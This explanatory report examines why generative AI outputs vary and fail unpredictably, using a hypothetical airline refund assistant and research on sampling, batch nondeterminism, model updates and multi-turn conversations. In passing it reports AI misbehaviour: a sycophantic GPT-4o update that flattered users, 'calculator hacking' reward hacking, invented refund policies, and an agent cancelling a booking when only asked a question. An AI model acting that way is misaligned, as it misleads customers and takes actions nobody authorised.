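# Why Unpredictable Outputs Make Generative AI Risky Where Expectations Are Fixed

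## What a deployment expects and how an AI output can break it

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies and public bodies have used text-generating systems for tasks that already had rules, such as quoting a refund policy, answering a patient's question or changing a booking. People have fixed expectations about how these tasks are done. An airline has one refund policy, so two customers in the same position expect the same answer about it.

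Generative AI does not fit such roles well because the people who deploy or use a system cannot predict what it will output for a given request or when it will fail. Much of this difficulty comes from how these systems produce text.

### How a model produces text

A language model is a program that predicts the next word from the words before it. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software draws a random number and picks a word according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the phrase and runs the longer phrase through the model, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the answer is complete. In practice, the model predicts tokens,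 which are words or pieces of words, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is.

The model answers questions using the same loop. Jurafsky and Martin explain that answers are likely continuations of questions because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", the word "Charles" is likely, and "Darwin" is likely after that. Developers then train the model further on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions. The loop always produces a next token, even if the right answer never appeared in the training text.

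A model's answer depends mainly on its training and on the context, which is the text of the conversation so far. A company that wants the model to play a role therefore writes instructions, called the system prompt, and places them before anything the user types. An airline's system prompt might describe a refund assistant, set out the refund policy and list subjects the assistant should refuse to discuss. The prompt makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't limit the model to a fixed list of answers.

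Such a product usually involves two organisations, a provider that trains the model and a deployer that uses it in a product or service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, similarly distinguishes the model from the finished system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The most relevant case here is a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

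The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" and "provider" a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's page of definitions, defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An airline that brands its own assistant may well be both in law. The Act also defines an "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use. The maker of a general-purpose model doesn't specify how it should handle airline refunds, so the airline has to.

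### Three ways to automate a refund desk

The oldest option is a scripted menu, where callers press 1 for a cancelled flight or 2 for a change of plan. With five choices at each of three levels, the menu has 125 endings. Someone at the airline wrote each one, and a lawyer could read them all in an afternoon. Callers whose problem isn't on the menu get annoyed, but they cannot hear a policy that nobody at the airline wrote.

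A classifier assigns free text one label from a fixed list, such as twelve refund categories with a prepared reply for each. Its mistakes can be baffling, and it might file a medical cancellation under "changed my mind". But the worst it can do is send one of the twelve approved replies to the wrong person.

A generative model has no such list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible sequences of fifty tokens, about the length of a short reply. Nearly all are gibberish with negligible probability, but the fluent ones still far outnumber what any team could review. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism*, a guide for software developers, contrasts this with conventional interfaces, which limit what users can enter and define what comes back. It calls the open-ended version "truly a bad idea" from the standpoint of robust design, but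 acknowledges its appeal, since models often make good sense of vague requests from non-experts. For example, a generative model may give a useful reply to a customer who types three rambling paragraphs about a missed connection, which a menu could not interpret.

### Writing the expectations down

A menu's script is also its specification, but a deployer of a generative model needs a separate one. This specification can be defined as an operating envelope, which covers the users, requests, tools and conditions the deployer intends the system to work for, and the outputs that count as acceptable.

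Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that calling an AI system reliable is meaningful only if three things are stated: what counts as failure, the envelope, and the evidence. Their definition of failure includes unacceptable processes as well as wrong answers, so a privacy breach or an unauthorised action counts even if the customer is satisfied. Their envelope covers the intended users, expected inputs, assumptions about tools, changes in context that the deployer foresees, and any adversarial conditions. This report uses "envelope" more broadly to include acceptable outputs, which they cover in the definition of failure. Evidence comes from testing before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

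The evidence also goes out of date. If the airline edits the system prompt, changes its policy, connects a new tool or moves to the provider's next model, Pan and colleagues would have it document the change and retest whatever the change affects. That standard is demanding for a product whose prompt may change every week.

A hypothetical airline has a refund assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month. The airline gives a full refund within 24 hours of booking and a voucher minus a €40 fee after that. Human staff handle anything involving illness or death. The assistant can look up a booking and, once the customer confirms, cancel it. Customers write in English or Spanish about their own trips. These details cover most of what the deployment expects, and an output can break those expectations in several ways.

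Two customers cancel the same fare thirty hours after booking. One reads that she will get a voucher for the fare minus €40, the other that he will get a voucher for the full fare. The answers conflict, so at least one is wrong.

Another customer asks the airline's assistant whether he should fly with chest pain and receives three paragraphs of medical advice. Even if the advice is sound, it is out of scope because the airline didn't deploy the assistant for that purpose.

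A third customer asks about refunds after a volcanic eruption, which the policy doesn't mention, and the assistant gives a sixty-day "natural events" window that does not exist. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a real customer who got wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot.

A fourth asks how much she would get back if she cancelled, and the assistant cancels the booking. Only an agent, a model connected to tools that let it act as well as write, can make this kind of error.

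These failures can happen without any single component breaking. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the model presents as current and a technician then follows. The same could happen with refunds if last year's fee schedule were still in the database.

They also count a system as reliable when it lacks grounds for an answer and declines or hands the customer to a person. The airline's metrics should reflect this. The volcano question should end with a human agent, but a dashboard that tracks only the share of conversations completed without staff would count that as a failure. Low failure rates also matter at this volume, since a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations affects about ten customers a month.

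### Error and unpredictability are different problems

Two versions of the airline's assistant could each handle 95% of 100,000 monthly conversations correctly and get 5,000 wrong. Version A fails on every booking that includes an infant and on nothing else, so the airline can send those bookings to its staff and run version A on the rest without errors. Version B's failures follow no pattern that anyone can find, so the airline has to either check all 100,000 conversations or accept the 5,000 bad ones.

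Real models are much like version B, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. The paper argues that large models' average performance is predictable, but their specific capabilities, inputs and outputs are hard to foresee. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day.

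They gave examples for each part. On capabilities, they cited OpenAI's GPT-3 family, in which every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 8% accuracy, and the 175-billion-parameter model reached 80%. On inputs, they cited AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for role-play. Players found that the right messages could get it to discuss any topic, so a product with one apparent purpose had the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

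Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict if a defendant will reoffend. They chose this task because they think nobody should use language models for it. Their largest model, which was not built for the task, predicted reoffending with 63% accuracy, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, and its errors showed a similar racial skew. To show how unpredictable outputs can be, they also asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems and made up some of the details.

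They also explained why companies would deploy such systems anyway. Smooth averages make the investment look safe, while the surprises appear later, in use. A deployer can make the same mistake on a smaller scale by judging an assistant from a good demonstration.

### Predicting success instead of the exact words

The *Predictable AI* research programme tries to make systems like version B behave more like version A. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by researchers from Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, proposes forecasting whether a model's output will be valid, meaning correct, safe, or acceptable on some other measure the user cares about. It recommends giving up on forecasting the exact words, because novel output is often the reason for using the model.

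Their illustration has six self-driving cars, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two more on both together. The last two cars' failures show no simple pattern. A passenger would care a great deal which car they were riding in, even though all six have the same average.

They define unpredictability as the error that remains after the best available predictor has done its work. In the simplest case:

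Q = the minimum, over predictors p̂ in a family F, of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the request, s the system, u the user, V the validity of the outcome and v the validity that actually results. F is the set of predictors that stay within given limits on data and computing, and S scores each forecast, with lower being better. A common choice for S is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. For version A, the best predictor checks for an infant and scores 0. For version B, the best predictor forecasts 95% every time, for an average score of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0475.

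So unpredictability depends partly on who is predicting. A better predictor might find a pattern in version B that everyone else had missed. But it can't remove genuine chance, and a model that samples its words chooses them partly by chance.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that "a model that always fails is fully predictable", so it looks for high validity and low unpredictability together. Its "validity envelope" is the largest set of cases in which expected validity stays above one threshold and the predictor's error stays below another. An operating envelope records what the airline wants from the assistant. The airline is at risk wherever that envelope extends beyond the validity envelope, which describes what the assistant can foreseeably deliver.

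In an early test, a small separate predictor screened requests to four versions of GPT-3 for data wrangling, which means turning messy text into tidy data. It rejected every request that it gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. More than half the failures still got through, even though the task was much narrower than talking to airline customers.

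### How much of the 2022 argument still holds

The claim about smooth averages has held up well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attributed reported breakdowns of scaling laws in small models to poor tuning of the training settings. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256 they found an accurate one, starting from models of 4 million parameters.

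Some of the apparent suddenness of new capabilities comes from how they are scored. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 50% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 12.5% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 73% of the time, so steady progress on digits looks like a leap in arithmetic. But better scoring doesn't eliminate the irregularity. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. That proportion comes from one set of experiments, and they also found that changing the set-up could alter the trend for the same task. A deployer buys a finished model, so this irregularity matters to it mostly when the provider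 replaces that model with a new one.

The 2022 argument looks largely right about open-ended inputs and outputs, the part most relevant to the refund desk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that pass difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, and that give inconsistent outputs to identical or similar inputs. Its evidence stops before December 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, but they still answer open-ended text with open-ended text. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict performance in real use. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) starts from the same gap and cites an Anthropic survey of 81,000 users in which reliability was the top concern.

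Developers can now forecast some failure rates, which is the biggest change since 2022. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates after release. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change, though it usually did better in categories where rates had changed by half or more.

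The study's least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success used in training). It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. With one reply per conversation, the refund desk would have planned for about two incidents a month and had about 35. The study also excluded traffic from businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which is how an airline would normally connect. An airline could try the same method on its own conversation logs before switching models.

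A failure rate doesn't identify which conversation will go wrong. The successors to *Predictable AI* are more relevant to that problem. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that scores a model together with a predictor of its successes, so a developer can raise the score by making failures easier to predict. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), researchers rated tasks on the demands they make, such as reasoning and domain knowledge, and trained a predictor on those ratings. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the aim as predicting performance on new tasks.

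Given one task that GPT-4o would get right and one that it would get wrong, the predictor ranked the first higher 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These tasks were similar to those in the predictor's training data. A refund desk would need ratings and results for its own customers' questions before it could rely on similar accuracy.

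## Why an identical request can get different answers

The two customers who cancelled the same fare and read different refund amounts may have typed the same words. The software draws each token partly at random, the hardware rounds its arithmetic differently from one run to the next, and the provider sometimes changes the model or its settings while keeping the product's name. A deployer can usually turn off the random draw but has much less control over the arithmetic and the provider's changes.

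### The random draw

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Suppose the refund assistant has written "You will receive a" and only three words could plausibly follow: "voucher" with a score of 2, "refund" with 1 and "credit" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11, so "voucher" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%.

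| Temperature | "voucher" | "refund" | "credit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

The model's scores are the same in every row (some rows add up to 101% because of rounding). A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the model picks the highest-scoring word more often.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, gives a similar example, in which a support agent picks its next step. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time and denies the request 1.9% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a denial falls to about 0.08%. If all 100,000 of the airline's monthly conversations reached that point with the same scores, the lower temperature would cut denials from about 1,900 a month to about 80.

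Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9, the denial in Hydari and Iqbal's example would be removed, because the other three options already add up to 98%. But both methods filter by probability alone, so with the same setting at temperature 1, "refund" in the table above would remain an option even if the airline only gives vouchers.

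Small chances of picking a less likely token also add up over a whole answer. If the most likely token has a 99% probability at each of fifty steps, the software picks it all fifty times in only about 61% of answers.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw. Because the formula would then divide by zero, most software treats this setting as a special case and always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. A deployer can also keep the draw and fix its seed, the starting value from which an algorithm produces the "random" numbers. The same seed with the same probabilities gives the same tokens. But a seed can't stop a web page or a database from changing between runs, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

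### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give one answer per request, but on a shared server it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

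The cause is how computers add. They store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

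A language model does a huge number of these additions for each token, often in a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds 1.00012 to 1.

Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to how busy the server is. The changing order is often attributed to the graphics chip (GPU), whose many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable sequence. The lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong by running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and getting exactly the same result each time.

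A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. In a large batch, each core can work through whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the order of the additions. The airline's assistant might therefore round its numbers one way at 3 a.m. and another way during a storm, when thousands of people are rebooking.

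A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Standard serving software still lacks this property. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%, in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. Among other batch effects, it found that the software chooses between faster and slower routines based on batch size, and two routines that compute the same sum can round it differently. *Vosti* (2026) similarly argues that repeatable output depends on the whole serving system, including the scheduler and the cache of earlier text.

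### How a tiny difference becomes a different answer

Rounding differences usually have no visible effect because the most likely token is too far ahead, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of one question. In the first run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the second, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so the two runs chose different words. Each word then became part of the context for every later token, and the answers diverged from there.

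*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured output probabilities on four models small enough to run on one GPU. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably with the batch, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. An assistant that gives the €40 fee a probability close to 1 will probably state it under any load, but one that gives two refund rules similar probabilities may switch between them as the load changes. The same shifts happen above temperature zero, where the random draw makes them harder to notice.

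Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects accuracy by running four small open-weight models (models anyone can download) at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups.

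The competition has only 30 problems, so that figure amounts to about three problems. On a larger test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. Individual answers varied far more. The length of its answer to a given competition problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length. Ganguli and colleagues described the same pattern in 2022, with steady average performance but erratic individual outputs. A refund desk's monthly accuracy could stay stable while individual customers' answers changed with the load.

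Doing the arithmetic in a 32-bit format called FP32 removed almost all of this variation. But FP32 calculations take more computing power, and storing the model in FP32 doubles the memory it needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore released a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main operations so that they add numbers in the same order at any batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. Improving one component cut the repeatable version's time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software took.

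The developers of SGLang built on this work in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. They ran sets of 50 trials under varying batch conditions. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a set, while the deterministic mode produced only one. The deterministic mode had an average slowdown of 34%, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

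One user's request for repeatable output can also slow answers for others. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single such request could force its whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. A provider has little reason to offer repeatable output to one airline if doing so slows everyone else's answers.

The slowdown from making outputs repeatable may be shrinking. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, two popular serving programs, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings on larger models spread over several GPUs. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast routines and holds constant the few values that would otherwise change with the batch. But it has to be tuned to the expected traffic, and it guarantees repeatable output only while those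 values stay constant.

As of late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes batch invariance as a beta feature that users can turn on with one setting. It lists the models vLLM's developers have checked, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and warns that the mode may be slower. The mode also works above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed, so a deployer can get varied answers and still reproduce any of them.

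All this assumes the deployer controls the servers. An airline that runs an open-weight model can turn on vLLM's mode today, but one that rents a model through a provider's API depends on what the provider offers. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed usually cannot remove the variation caused by a managed service's batching and hardware.

### When the provider changes the model

A provider can also change the model a customer is using. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the update, reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

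OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably increased it.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

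By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, someone who sent the same message to "GPT-4o" every day could have reached the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that it had given too little detail about the changes in its release notes.

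This wasn't a rare kind of event. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in about a year.

A provider can change the answers without retraining the model at all. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

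- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour by clearing the model's old reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
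- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The company had tested the new prompt line for several weeks before release and seen no problem. It found the drop only when it ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews.

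The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, patchy decline. Anthropic said the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Its programming interface was unaffected, so companies that called the model directly would have seen no change, but those that had built products on Anthropic's toolkit for agents would have been exposed to the problems.

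An airline's refund desk would struggle to spot a change like this in its own figures. If its success rate fell from 95% to 94%, the airline would need to grade about 8,000 conversations from before the change and 8,000 from after it to detect the drop reliably, by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% significance level). The desk handles that many conversations every few days, but someone has to grade them. The lower rate would mean another 1,000 failed conversations a month.

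### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Suppose the airline removes all these sources of variation by running its own model at temperature zero with batch-invariant software and never updating anything. The assistant could still answer the volcano question with the invented sixty-day window. Everyone who sent that request would then get the same wrong answer, even if random sampling had produced it only 3% of the time. Determinism could also remove the error, if the correct answer happened to have the highest probability at each step.

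The guarantee also covers only requests that are identical down to the last character. Changing one word changes the scores of every token that follows, and sometimes the answer too. Two customers with the same refund rights will almost never send the model the same text, because customers rarely type the same sentence and the assistant's context also contains their booking numbers, fares and dates.

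*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates three goals that people often merge under the word "deterministic". Bitwise determinism means exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means that the mix of outputs stays the same over many runs, though individual answers differ. Semantic stability means that the substance stays the same even if the wording changes. The refund desk mostly needs semantic stability. One customer can read "a €40 fee applies" and another "we deduct €40", as long as both get the same voucher.

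Exact repeatability is still useful to engineers. If a repeatable system answers the same request differently after an edit, the edit must have caused the change. Repeatability also lets engineers replay a conversation that went wrong and look for the reason.

### Does repeatable output hide risks?

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic inference "kills", because it hides what a model might otherwise do. Their safety argument starts with a prompt that has a probability q of producing a harmful answer. If someone draws k independent answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is:

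1 − (1 − q)^k

If each sampled reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 16 independent samples is about 15%. A tester who looks only at the greedy answer may see a safe reply and record a risk of zero. Testers should take seriously the risk that this method can miss.

The paper's figures are much weaker evidence, because they illustrate the argument and shouldn't count as measurements of the models named. The caption of its safety table places the patterns "in our simulations", and another table refers to its "simulated values". The safety table gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill a harmful-answer rate of 3% with greedy decoding and 28% with eight samples per prompt. For Phi-2, an older and smaller model, the rates are 60% and 75%.

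Even taken at face value, the comparison is between one attempt and eight. If each sampled answer had a 4% chance of being harmful on every prompt, eight samples would produce at least one harmful answer 28% of the time. DeepSeek's apparent jump from 3% to 28% could therefore be due almost entirely to the extra attempts. The rate per answer would be higher if the risk were concentrated in some of the prompts, but the table doesn't include that rate. The eight-sample risk applies to someone who keeps pressing "regenerate", not to a refund customer who reads one reply.

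The paper's argument that sampling improves reasoning has a similar problem, because a question counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. A customer who received 16 different refund amounts would have no way of knowing which was correct.

Other studies support the advice about testing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent the same prompts many times, found harmful answers at every temperature it tried, and warns that three or fewer samples can badly understate the risk. However, *The Instability of Safety* also found that behaviour was most stable at temperature zero, which fits poorly with the idea that deployers should prefer randomness.

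Much of the disagreement comes from treating deterministic inference and greedy decoding as the same thing. Batch-invariant software only keeps the arithmetic consistent, and it can run at any temperature, as it does in vLLM's and SGLang's seeded modes. Joshi and colleagues, however, test determinism by setting the temperature to zero, and they say this corresponds to what batch-invariant software provides. They do accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

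A deployer can therefore sample repeatedly and still replay any answer exactly. The airline could ask its assistant the volcano question under 1,000 different seeds, count the answers that contain an invented refund window, and replay each of those to find where it went wrong.

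## How rewording and long conversations change the answer

Running the volcano question under 1,000 seeds tests only one wording, and customers will use many others. "Can I get my money back?" and "Am I entitled to a refund?" mean the same thing to a person but are different inputs to the model. Training tends to make the answer probabilities similar when the meanings are similar, but they need not be equal.

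The airline cannot list every possible wording in advance. Suppose a customer's message has six places where any of five phrases would sound natural. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, versions. If the message also contains four facts that could come in any order, there are 24 times as many, or 375,000. The assistant handles fewer conversations than that in three months. The count also leaves out typing errors and messages in Spanish.

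### How much wording matters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts and kept their meaning the same. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from that year, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to formatting. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the researchers could not recommend one format for every model.

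Part of the sensitivity in studies like this may come from the marking, because a rigid marking program can reject a correct answer that is phrased unexpectedly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions on six benchmarks and compared rigid marking with marking by another language model. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions under rigid marking. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when a language model marked the answers.

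People also marked a sample of the answers, and their verdict was the same under all 12 versions for 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording has little effect. The other 27% are a concern for a refund desk, because at least one version changed whether the answer was right. On graduate-level science questions, that share was 48%. The test was also less demanding than real use, because it reworded the instructions around each question, whereas customers reword the question itself.

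Newer models have fairly stable average accuracy, but individual answers still change with rewording, much as they do with server load. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how small changes to a prompt template alter the way parts of a question combine to influence the output. Its results for 50 open-source models suggest that several factors affect sensitivity, so there may be no single fix.

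### Splitting one request over several messages

Customers often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this lowers a model's accuracy. It first appeared as a preprint in May 2025, and ICLR (2026), a major machine-learning conference, named it an Outstanding Paper.

The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split them into pieces, which they call shards. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. The first piece is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next three add his sister, the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60. A model that answers at this point would probably give three hours. The fifth piece adds the melting,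 which destroys eight snowballs an hour and makes the answer five hours.

A language model drafted the pieces, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. GPT-4o-mini then simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per message, whichever fitted the conversation. The model under test wasn't told that more details were coming. It could attempt an answer after every message, and only its best attempt counted, so it had more chances than a model that received everything at once.

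The study covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then among the strongest. Each model did six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Each task had about 100 instructions, each run ten times, and the study simulated more than 200,000 conversations in total.

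Splitting the instructions lowered scores by an average of 39% in relative terms. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths. To check whether rewording caused the drop, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, and the models kept 95% of their original scores. Rewording therefore explains little of the loss, although it lowered the scores of three of the weaker models by 8% to 14%.

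For each instruction, the study calculated two measures from the scores of the ten runs:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose two assistants each answer ten refund questions ten times, and both are right 60% of the time. The first always gets the same six questions right and the other four wrong, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second gets each of nine questions right in six or seven of the ten runs and always gets the tenth wrong, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. The first assistant's failures are predictable, like version A's, but most of the second's are not.

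Splitting the instructions reduced the models' aptitude by only 16% on average but raised their unreliability by 112%. Scores for good and bad runs of the same instruction were typically 50 points apart. Stronger models were more reliable when they got all the details at once, but not when the details came in pieces. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 for complete requests but barely helped for split requests. GPT-4o's unreliability on those was still 29.7, even with the simulated user also at temperature zero, because one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

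This happened even though most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, well within what the models could handle. In a smaller experiment on 31 instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49 when the details came in two messages instead of one. Those instructions were unusually complicated, with eight details each, so the effect might be smaller for simpler requests.

Translation was an exception. When Laban and colleagues gave two models a German document two sentences at a time, the scores did not fall, probably because the models could translate each part separately. By the same reasoning, a customer who asks about baggage and then about seats should be fairly safe, but the danger is greater when each message changes the answer to the same question.

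### How early guesses cause later errors

The context includes the model's own replies, so a guess in the first reply becomes part of the input for the second.

Laban and colleagues found signs of this in the maths and programming tasks. Models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the late first attempts may have been on easier problems. But later answers looked like patched versions of earlier ones, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete request.

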